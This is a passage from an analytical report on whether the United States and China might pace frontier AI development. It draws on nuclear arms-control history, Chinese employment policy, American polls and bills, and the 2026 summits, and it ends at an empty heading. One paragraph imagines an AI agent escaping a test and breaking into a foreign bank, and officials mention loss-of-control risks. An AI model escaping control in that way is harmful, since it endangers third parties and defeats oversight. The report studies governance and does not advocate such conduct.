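The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 called on most countries to forgo nuclear weapons, which they did not yet have. Stafford and Trager interpret the treaty as a trade and describe how it became one. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Other countries, several of them advanced enough to build such weapons, objected that this would permanently divide the world into countries that had them and countries that did not.

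The superpowers began revising the draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967. The final version committed members to share peaceful nuclear technology and required that inspections not hold back their economic development. Forecasters in the 1960s had expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within a few decades, according to CNAS, but there are nine today. North Korea is the only country to have left the treaty.

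Some scholars reject this interpretation. Swango, whose work Stafford and Trager discuss, argues that the United States did not commit itself to helping every member, and notes that it was willing to share technology with countries outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the countries without weapons insisted on a promise of technology before they would join. The promise became more valuable after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, when most suppliers began to require buyers to join non-proliferation agreements. However, some studies find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although joining the treaty reduced this risk. Alliances also helped limit the spread of weapons, because countries under American protection had less need for them.

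Their model helps explain why a leader might share technology instead of paying its rival to stop. If the leader pays, it can keep advancing until the follower is too far behind to threaten to race again. The leader then has no reason to keep paying. The follower can foresee this and may refuse the deal. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word.

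Such a deal can sometimes work even when the leader cannot see whether the follower is doing secret research, but only if the decisive technology is far off or accidents are very likely or damaging. The first condition would not hold if superintelligence were only a few years away.

The treaty also let the two superpowers keep their weapons and gave them only a vague duty to negotiate disarmament. It is therefore a better precedent for the United States and China jointly restraining other countries, as Tegmark expects, than for the two restraining each other.

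### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* warns that both now seem ready to deploy more. Verification had already broken down. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, says the two countries have also lost a regular channel for discussing disputes, which makes it easier for each to assume the worst.

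In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump first said this sounded like a good idea, but did not take up the offer. On the day the treaty expired, he called it badly negotiated and asked for a "new, improved, and modernized" one (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Calls for Arms Treaty With Russia as New START Expires*, 2026). American officials complained mainly that the treaty left out tactical nuclear weapons, of which Russia has more (Arms Control Today, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*), and that it left out China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that true arms control was now impossible without China (PBS, *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*).

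China has little reason to join the United States and Russia in limiting nuclear weapons. It has more than 600 warheads, while they are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), an arms-control podcast episode, discussed a reported informal understanding between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months after New START expired. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no talks on limiting weapons, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

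The United States held out for a broader arms treaty with Russia and now has none, which is a bad sign for an AI agreement. American and Russian officials had decades of practice at negotiating limits on weapons that are fairly easy to count. CNAS also found that successful agreements tend to lead to others, so diplomats who want to limit AI have less to build on than they would have had a few years ago.

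The history of nuclear arms control is weaker evidence about what China would accept in AI. China rejects nuclear limits because its arsenal is roughly an eighth the size of the American or Russian one, and a cap at current levels would preserve that gap. In AI, China is months behind the United States, so a limit might leave it much closer to parity than a nuclear cap would.

### What the tally leaves out

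The 61% success rate mainly measures how often limits last once they exist, so it is too high as an estimate of how often rivals manage to restrain themselves. The CNAS list consists mostly of limits that somebody adopted. It omits the Baruch Plan and the Geneva conference of 1932, where 31 countries failed to agree on limiting their armed forces.

States also tend to sign agreements that require little of them. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that countries comply so often with treaties in general because many treaties require only slightly more than their members would have done anyway. No country was about to put a military base on the moon, for instance, so it is hard to say how much the ban on such bases restrained anyone.

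The number also depends on how one counts. Chemical weapons appear in several entries, while five agreements on strategic nuclear weapons, from SALT I to New START, share a single entry. Japan's restrictions on firearms count as a 250-year success, despite Howell's evidence that guns remained common. The verdicts date from 2022, and since then New START has expired and five European countries that border Russia have left the ban on landmines.

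There is also a bias in the other direction, because two governments that quietly decide not to build a weapon may leave no agreement for historians to find. CNAS includes a few of these cases, such as neutron bombs, but there could be others.

The listed agreements most relevant to the United States and China are the five that capped the main forces of rival great powers: interwar navies, missile defences, intermediate-range missiles, strategic nuclear weapons, and conventional forces in Europe. None of those limits is still in force. Third countries helped to undermine several of them. Russia, for example, complained that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles did not bind China. But the interwar naval limits lasted 14 years, and the ABM Treaty on missile defences lasted 30. This record is discouraging for a ban that must hold indefinitely, but much less so for a five-year pause, if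 the rivals can agree on one.

### How AI differs from earlier weapons

Most of these agreements limited weapons that governments already had and understood. Lamberth and Scharre also list bans that came early, including those on blinding lasers, on changing the environment as a weapon, and on nuclear weapons in space. Early bans have an advantage because armed forces do not yet depend on the weapon. But most of these early bans covered weapons of doubtful value. Lamberth and Scharre also count the ban on biological weapons as early, which is questionable because Japan had used them in China during the Second World War and the United States had built a stockpile.

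Good rules are also hard to write while a technology is still changing. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas. In 1915 Germany released gas from canisters, which the wording did not cover. Scharre and Lamberth therefore recommend that early bans define a weapon by its purpose instead of its technical details. For AI, a ban on building superintelligence would not become outdated, but inspectors could not easily tell when someone had broken it. They could check a limit on training operations more easily, but better algorithms would gradually make the limit less useful.

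Races may also differ in how they reward progress. Stafford and Trager point out that one more warship is worth less to a country with a hundred than to a country with one, so rivals with large fleets can stop building without losing much. A country racing to invent the atomic bomb gains almost nothing until it succeeds, and then gains a great deal. Stafford and Trager think AI shares features of both races, because each improvement is useful now and a later breakthrough might be decisive. If so, there is no obvious point at which a government has enough AI capability.

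Finally, private companies build AI and sell it to the public. Governments were almost the only customers for battleships and missiles, so they could end production by cancelling orders. Even so, American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to work against the 1927 naval conference, and the public found out when he sued them for unpaid fees. AI companies have far more customers, and a limit on development would threaten revenue that does not come from any government.

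States have restricted profitable civilian products before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the largest producers came to support the agreement. But those producers could sell substitutes. A company barred from training a more capable model would have no substitute for it, though sales of its existing models would soften the loss.

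## Whether fear of unrest is slowing AI in China and the United States

AI may put many people out of work, which building battleships rarely did, and those people can protest or vote. Rulers tend to resist technology that could bring them down, which Acemoglu and Robinson call the political replacement effect, so a government might slow AI even without a treaty. The best evidence comes from China, where officials have worried about AI and jobs since 2024 and have already acted on that worry.

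### What worries Chinese policymakers

*China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, describes two small surveys of people who inform Chinese AI regulation and company policy. Sheehan gave about 12 of them a list of risks and asked how worried they were about each over the coming decade. In early 2024 they ranked AI's effect on jobs sixth out of seven. In early 2026 they ranked it second, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the other risks.

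Sheehan calls the surveys "very unscientific". Another dozen people might have produced a different ranking, and those who took part may have given the answers they thought were safe. Jobs could also have risen in the ranking partly because other risks came to seem less pressing. But official documents changed in the same direction, which makes the result more believable. A 2024 framework on AI safety mentioned only that AI was changing traditional views of employment, while the 2025 version warned of a significant fall in demand for traditional labour.

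The list also included catastrophic risk, which seems to have ranked well below jobs in 2026. The surveys therefore suggest that China's policy community is more open to limits on deployment, such as delaying robotaxis to protect jobs, than to limits on development, such as delaying the training of more capable models to prevent a catastrophe.

Sheehan thinks officials came to the problem late because of their experience between 1980 and 2020, when China's output per person grew 25-fold and most people who lost work in one industry eventually found something better in another. But wages and hiring never fully recovered after the Covid lockdowns ended in late 2022. Youth unemployment reached a record 18.9% in August 2025 and was still 16.9% in March 2026, according to *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026). The worry has apparently reached the top of the government.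 Semafor, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that China's largest employers left a vice premier "shaken" when they warned him what AI might do to their workforces.

### Wuhan's robotaxis

In 2024 the technology company Baidu began rolling out robotaxis in Wuhan. That June a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology companies of taking drivers' livelihoods. Most of the letter concerned ride-hailing apps, but the passages on robotaxis spread online, and the argument grew when a Baidu car hit a jaywalking pedestrian a couple of weeks later. Scanlon writes that the authorities then froze Baidu's approvals for new autonomous vehicles and its expansion into more cities for several months in the second half of 2024.

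Several influential people in Chinese AI policy separately told Sheehan that the dispute made officials take job losses seriously. He finds that effect oddly large for a short burst of online anger. One person told him that drivers had also staged a kind of strike, repeatedly ordering robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute until the service stopped working. Sheehan could find no record of this, but if it happened, it would help explain the officials' reaction, because the Communist Party watches closely for collective action.

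Wuhan is the clearest case of Chinese authorities slowing an AI product after an outcry over jobs, although the collision gave them a second reason to delay approvals. Baidu could not put more cars on the road, but nothing in either account suggests that it had to stop improving its driving software.

Meituan, the food-delivery company, shows the difference between the two kinds of limit within a single firm. An industry representative told Scanlon in November 2025 that Meituan had held back its autonomous delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect the company's millions of couriers. This is one person's account, but if it is right, the pressure did not stop Meituan from joining the competition to build frontier models seven months later.

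The authorities can also restrict the whole industry at once. Singer recounts in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that Chinese technology companies had to switch off AI functions across the country during the four-day university entrance exam in 2025. This was to prevent cheating in an exam that many Chinese people regard as their fairest chance of getting ahead.

### Risk assessments and rulings on dismissal

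China's main policy on using AI is the AI+ plan, formally the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (August 2025). It calls for faster adoption in almost every industry and sets targets of more than 70% penetration for AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also tells officials to assess the employment risks of AI applications and to steer innovation towards uses that create jobs.

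Sheehan at first thought the assessments were an empty phrase. A few months later, a standards body finalised a national standard that includes guidance on assessing how generative AI applications affect employment. The guidance is general and voluntary, but Chinese regulators often start this way. They first required labels on AI-generated content in 2021, barely enforced the rule, and spent the next four years making it precise.

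Labour authorities have also acted on individual cases. A Beijing technology company dismissed an employee after automating their job, and argued that AI was a "material change" in circumstances, which can justify ending a contract under Chinese law. The arbitrator disagreed, because a material change has to be unforeseeable and outside the employer's control, like a natural disaster, and the company had chosen to adopt AI. The company had to pay 791,815 yuan (about $114,000), according to Stephen G. in *China on AI Job Loss*. Beijing's labour bureau published the case in December 2025 as a model for similar disputes, and Semafor reports a court ruling to the same effect.

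Scanlon likens the model case to a binding precedent, but Stephen G. is more doubtful. A Beijing lawyer told him that arbitrators in the city would refer to it and those in other provinces might. Employers can get around it by using short-term contracts or agency workers, or by not replacing people who leave. Many dismissed workers never go to arbitration, partly because they fear a record of it will deter future employers.

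Even a well-enforced rule would protect only people who already have jobs. A company that cannot dismiss its staff can still automate by hiring fewer graduates, and young people are the group whose unemployment worries the government most. Sheehan guesses that the authorities see the rulings as a way to gain time by slowing the transition.

Delay is attractive because compensating displaced workers would be expensive. Between 2016 and 2020, China's central government committed 100 billion yuan to support about 1.3 million displaced coal workers, roughly 77,000 yuan each, and expected local governments to contribute similar sums. At that rate, supporting 13 million workers displaced by AI would cost the central government 1 trillion yuan. China's core AI industry was worth a little over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI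 advances* (2026). Many local governments are already in debt and behind on wages.

### The October guidelines

China's labour ministry promised a policy on AI and jobs in January 2026 (Xinhua, *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs*, 2026), and the State Council published it on 23 October. Under the guidelines, local governments should introduce AI first in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, and be prudent about the scope, intensity and pace of its use in labour-intensive industries. Farquharson notes that earlier official documents had discussed the risk to jobs, but that no body of such authority had so plainly called for slower adoption.

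The guidelines also strengthen the risk assessments. When an AI project needs permission to enter a market and might eliminate many jobs, officials have to assess its effect on employment as part of their review. They assess other projects as needed. This gives local officials a formal opportunity to delay projects such as robotaxi fleets.

The State Council, however, set no numerical limit on automation and no penalty for moving too fast. It encourages but does not require companies to warn workers before introducing AI on a large scale. In 2025 Liu Qingfeng, the head of the AI company iFlytek and a member of China's legislature, had proposed a grace period of 6–12 months before layoffs. A trade union official suggested barring companies from replacing more than 30% of the workers in any one position. The guidelines include neither figure.

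Much of the document promotes AI. It calls for further work on the AI+ plan and an exceptionally fast expansion of university AI courses, and it directs state investment funds to support AI companies. By the end of 2025, more than 30% of Chinese manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan were using AI, and the government wants that share to keep rising. Business conditions also work against the government's request for prudence. Chinese economists mentioned in Farquharson's report expect weak demand to push companies to cut costs with AI. The resulting job losses would reduce demand further and give companies another reason to automate.

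The guidelines do not limit the development of AI models. They will probably redirect adoption towards some industries and delay it in others, but it is too early to measure either effect.

### The security minister's six risks

China's Ministry of State Security is responsible for protecting the Communist Party's rule, so fear of unrest should be strongest there. On 13 September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay in the magazine of China's internet regulator. Bloomberg called the essay, which lists six risks, one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI (*China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability*, Business Standard, 2026).

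| Risk | Source of the danger in Chen's account | Would slower AI development in China reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces spreading rumours with deepfakes, generated text and bots | Perhaps, if they use Chinese tools |
| Cyberattacks | Foreign models that find software flaws quickly | No |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign intelligence agencies, and Chinese users of foreign AI products | Hardly |
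| Technological imbalance | Countries that restrict exports and control standards | No |
| Social governance | Opaque or biased systems, and laws that lag behind | Yes |
| Warfare | Armed forces that see, judge and strike better with AI | No |

The answers in the last column are inferences from what Chen describes. They suggest that concern for the regime's security is at least as much a reason to race as to stop. Chen cites Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new stage in cyber conflict, and China would be no safer from those American models if it slowed work on its own. Job losses are not among the six risks.

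Chen's recommendations fit this reading. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wants stronger security reviews and a platform to monitor AI risks, but also more research on chips, software and the principles behind AI. He opens by calling AI the main arena of global technological competition. He did not mention American companies' calls to slow down, which Beijing has dismissed, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026).

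Chen's call for faster progress on laws that cover AI research and development, as well as its use, could matter more for frontier development than the other recommendations. On 1 September, another official, from the internet regulator, gave a reason for such laws by listing extreme loss of control among five main AI risks and tying it to sudden jumps in what models can do (钛媒体, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战*, 2026).

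But so far, officials who raise this danger have not asked anyone to slow down. Xi Jinping told a conference in July that AI must always remain under human control, but also compared it to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary on the speech, says that making AI trustworthy does not mean shackling its development. Zhang Hongshi (2026), the head of a provincial research academy, wrote in the People's Daily on 1 December that safety requirements should apply from model research onward. He proposed close monitoring of high-risk systems but no limit on their capabilities.

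### Control or catching up

Almost none of this evidence tests whether fear for the party's rule can outweigh the desire to win the AI race, because the measures do little to set China back. Keeping some robotaxis off the streets of Wuhan, for example, does not help the United States build a better model. A real test would involve a technology that threatens the party's control and in which China is also behind.

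The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 created those conditions. A chatbot that answers any question is a problem for a government that censors political discussion, and an American company had built the best one. From 2021 to 2023, China's most important AI rules were written by its internet regulator, whose main job is to control online content. In April 2023 the regulator published draft rules for generative AI that required generated content to be true and accurate, a standard no language model could meet.

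The final version came out that July. It called for companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted organisations that developed models without offering them to the Chinese public. According to Sheehan, top leaders' priorities had begun to shift from control to catching up, and the regulator diluted its rules and became more helpful to companies. The leadership also put the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, in charge of coordinating AI policy, probably in the second half of 2023.

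The strict draft is public, so anyone can compare what the regulator first wanted with what it settled for. The retreat suggests that China's leaders valued the chance to catch up more than the control they gave up.

However, the party did not give up very much. Companies still had to filter what their chatbots told the public, so it kept most of its censorship while Chinese developers caught up. It might not have relaxed the rules if that had meant losing this control. China's weak economy after the lockdowns was also a reason to relax them, even without an American lead. Sheehan acknowledges that his account of the decisions inside the government is partly hearsay.

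The episode is also weak evidence of what China's leaders would do if they thought a model might escape everyone's control. But it suggests that domestic fears are unlikely to slow Chinese development while the United States is ahead.

If the American lead explains the retreat, China should become stricter as it catches up. That lead briefly looked narrow in the summer of 2026. That July, Xi asked for AI to run fast and steadily, and no limit on development followed. This is only slight evidence against the prediction, because the gap soon widened again.

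### What Americans tell pollsters

Americans can pressure their government at elections, and polls show a lot of unease about AI. Poll results on AI development depend on the question asked.

| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Slow down or speed up AI development? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, April–May 2025 | 3,128 adults | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if capabilities develop more slowly, or develop them as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go as fast as possible |
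| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 5,023 adults | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% equally both |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

Pew asked about deploying AI, while the other three asked about developing it. The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for restrictions, so their wording calls for some care. The Future of Life Institute's 64% includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe. Gallup's question is the most useful for judging support for pacing because it includes the tradeoff, but it also combines AI safety with data security, which almost everybody wants.

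The pollsters did not ask people to choose between slower American development and a Chinese lead, the choice opponents of limits say the country faces. The polls also don't measure how many people would change their vote over AI, since a voter can want slower development and still choose a candidate for his or her position on prices or immigration. All of the polls predate the incidents and warnings of 2026, so opposition may have grown since.

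### Three bills and a lawsuit

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so whether it could slow development would depend on how the regulator used its power to block models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would mainly limit deployment, because a company waiting for approval could still use the model in its own research.

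The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and making developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would be pacing in the strict sense and the only clear limit on development in the three proposals. But it is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after passage.

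On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

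This lawsuit is the most direct attempt in either country to turn public fear into a limit on AI development, but it faces serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law generally must show that they have already lost money or property, and the danger described in this case lies mostly in the future. A judge may also hesitate to halt a large industry under a consumer protection law while Congress is considering bills on the subject.

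### Elections and unrest

Electoral pressure works more slowly than fear of unrest. Chinese authorities could freeze Baidu's approvals by administrative order within months of the outcry in Wuhan. An American bill has to pass both houses of Congress and usually needs the president's signature, and companies can lobby against it at every stage. Scanlon cites field experiments in which Chinese local governments answered 36% of citizens' queries, while American ones answered 22%. Answering a query is not the same as changing policy, but the results fit the view that officials who do not face competitive elections still watch closely for grievances.

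Public pressure has stopped Congress from loosening AI rules more often than it has produced new ones. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Evidently the administration either did not expect worried voters to punish it for siding with the companies or thought the race was worth that risk.

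American workers can also pressure their employers directly to limit AI. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and their new contract prevents studios from making them use AI. This is a deployment limit like the one in Wuhan, but the writers won it by organising openly. The party would treat a strike on that scale as a threat in itself, so it tries to act before one happens.

Democracy has one advantage for people who want to slow frontier AI development. Chinese officials respond to groups that visibly lose out, such as taxi drivers, but nobody in China can run a national campaign to stop superintelligence against the party's wishes. Americans can campaign on the issue, propose laws and sue. Electoral pressure has so far achieved less than fear of unrest, but a larger share of it is aimed at frontier development.

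Local opposition to data centres may already be slowing AI development slightly in the United States. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, found that local opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of them were worried about electricity bills, water and noise, but they also restricted AI development, intentionally or not, because training needs data centres. However, companies can often build elsewhere, and the four largest American cloud companies plan to spend about ten times that $64 billion in 2026 alone.

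### What governments have slowed

| Measure | Kind of limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on Baidu's robotaxis | Deployment | Lasted several months in 2024 |
| Pressure on Meituan's delivery vehicles | Deployment | Known from one industry contact |
| Chinese employment risk assessments | Deployment | Voluntary at first, now part of some project reviews |
| Chinese rulings on AI dismissals | Deployment | In force, with doubtful enforcement |
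| State Council guidelines | Deployment | In force, without numerical limits |
| MONITOR Act | Mainly deployment | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Depends on how the regulator blocks models | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Both | Discussion draft |
| Lawsuit against five AI developers | Development | Filed in November 2026 |
| Local opposition to data centres | Development, indirectly | Has blocked or delayed some projects |

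The best-documented slowdown is still the one in Wuhan, which affected one company's cars for part of a year. China has since introduced rules that could delay automation in labour-intensive industries, though the guidelines are only six weeks old. No government in either country has slowed the training of frontier models because it feared unrest or losing an election.

If concerns about stability were affecting frontier development in China, a regulator might stop or postpone a training run at a company such as Alibaba or DeepSeek and give social stability or loss of control as the reason. This would be evidence only if the company had enough chips for the run, since American export controls could otherwise explain the delay. Chen's proposed law on research and development could give officials the power to intervene in this way. If it lets them refuse permission to train a model, they will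 at least be able to slow development. If it requires only safety tests and registration, they probably do not intend to slow it.

Even if China's many developers merged into a few, development might not slow. A better indicator of a slowdown is the total compute that Chinese developers use for training.

In the United States, the equivalent evidence would be a regulator using a legal limit on the growth of capabilities, or a court order that stops a training run. In either country, the evidence would be strongest if the government kept the limit while its rival was still racing. In 2023 the Chinese government faced a mild version of the choice between keeping limits and competing, and it relaxed its rules.

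## What Washington and Beijing have agreed and refused

Neither government has slowed frontier training to calm its own public, but each might if the other did. American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Lima in November 2024 and at three summits in 2026. Their written statements are the best public evidence of what they want, because each government can quote them back to the other, which makes them much harder to disown than a remark to a reporter.

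### Nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. In their written accounts of the meeting, both governments affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for "prudent and responsible" development of military AI, without defining either word.

Neither country gave up much by making the promise. The United States had already adopted a similar policy in 2022, and few leaders would want to let software make that decision. The promise covers only the decision itself, so either country could still use AI to detect an attack, choose targets or recommend a strike. A president with a few minutes to act on a machine's warning might do little more than approve its advice. Neither government offered any way to check that the other was complying.

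Still, this is the clearest limit on AI that both governments have put in writing, though it did not lead to regular talks. Officials had met once in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and then official contact on AI safety stopped for two years, according to Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026).

### The Washington summit

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States used the session to propose an alert system for AI incidents that threaten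 national security.

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI side by side, and they match almost word for word. Both governments announced a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

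The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the title does not mean that the talks are about systems far more capable than people. The Chinese version calls it the "AI Dialogue" and does not mention a change of name. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue seventh among the eight results.

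If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and broke into a Chinese bank, Washington could use the incident channel to warn Beijing before Beijing mistook the break-in for an attack. But the White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that what each side would tell the other is also unclear. A government that could decide what to report would probably keep quiet about its most embarrassing failures.

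Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue could also address responses to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Neither government included these topics in its list. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but the Chinese list does not connect it to AI.

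Washington and Beijing also disagree about where the talks should lead. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomed the dialogue but said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China may expect more support there, particularly from the 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, that it formed AI partnerships with in July, according to Asia Times (2026).

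### Beijing's answer to pacing

Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing frontier AI development worldwide and said this would need China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

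The ministry's quoted reply gives no reason for its objection to pacing, so the usual explanations come from analysts. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that Beijing sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and will not endanger it after spending years narrowing the gap. Beijing also had grounds to suspect that the plan would protect the American lead, because Amodei said he wanted to keep the lead of democracies over autocracies "as large as possible" and to maintain export controls on advanced chips. Some analysts already regard those controls as a form of pacing that the United States has imposed on China alone.

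Chinese scholars had raised similar suspicions when Anthropic called in June for an option to pause. In Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Yao Xu and four colleagues point out that the company filed for a share sale three days before publishing the call. They also note that Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance protects Americans, while its engineers reportedly helped the US National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations. They doubt that a pause could work, arguing that models would go through several generations while diplomats negotiated and that no state is inclined to limit its own capabilities.

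Their evidence about Anthropic's motives is circumstantial. A company can want a higher share price and also be right about the danger. But an agreement depends less on whether the suspicion is fair than on whether China's leaders share it, and state media suggest they might. Thorbecke reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

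Beijing was refusing a company's proposal, so its refusal is weaker evidence against restraint than refusing an offer from Washington would be. The American government had not publicly offered to slow down, and Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" that same month. China's leaders have never had to answer a public American offer that would bind both countries equally. The Fudan scholars also object that a pause agreed only among companies would fail without enforcement by states.

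They also seem to share some worries about the dangers of AI. In the same month, China published the third edition of its AI safety framework, which covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia University, told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume. But the framework is not known to limit how capable a Chinese model may become.

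### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not describe Trump as accepting this appeal.

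Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). He told NBC that they had not discussed what the minimum would be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI*, 2026). The same day, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

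Bessent made the most specific claim, telling CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026). The official Chinese account of the meeting does not mention such an agreement.

It is hard to know what the leaders agreed because there is no joint text. Bessent first spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human. The first rule might forbid a drone to choose its own target, while under the last a general could order an attack and leave every later choice to software. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither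 government has explained how the agreement would work.

China may have accepted the rule and seen no need to publish it, or Bessent may have described a friendly exchange as an agreement. In the 2024 Lima statement, both governments put a narrower promise in writing. If they had agreed on a broader one in Shenzhen, they could have published a sentence about it just as easily.

### Chip controls

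On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

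The timing shows that the administration did not think the talks were worth delaying the controls for. Beijing had not promised to limit AI, so the administration gave up nothing by tightening the controls, but Beijing could easily see them as proof that Washington wants China to slow down alone. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators had predicted in July that Washington would tighten its controls, and thought this would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

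Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. If Chinese companies do not want H200s, Washington has less to offer in return for restraint. They would value a better chip more, at least until Chinese manufacturers could match it.

US export controls are negotiable in principle. In November 2025 the United States suspended a rule that extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended its newest controls on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. A month later Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Since the administration has relaxed controls for minerals and money, it might also relax them for a verified limit on AI, but it has not publicly proposed this.

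### Why a freeze suits neither side

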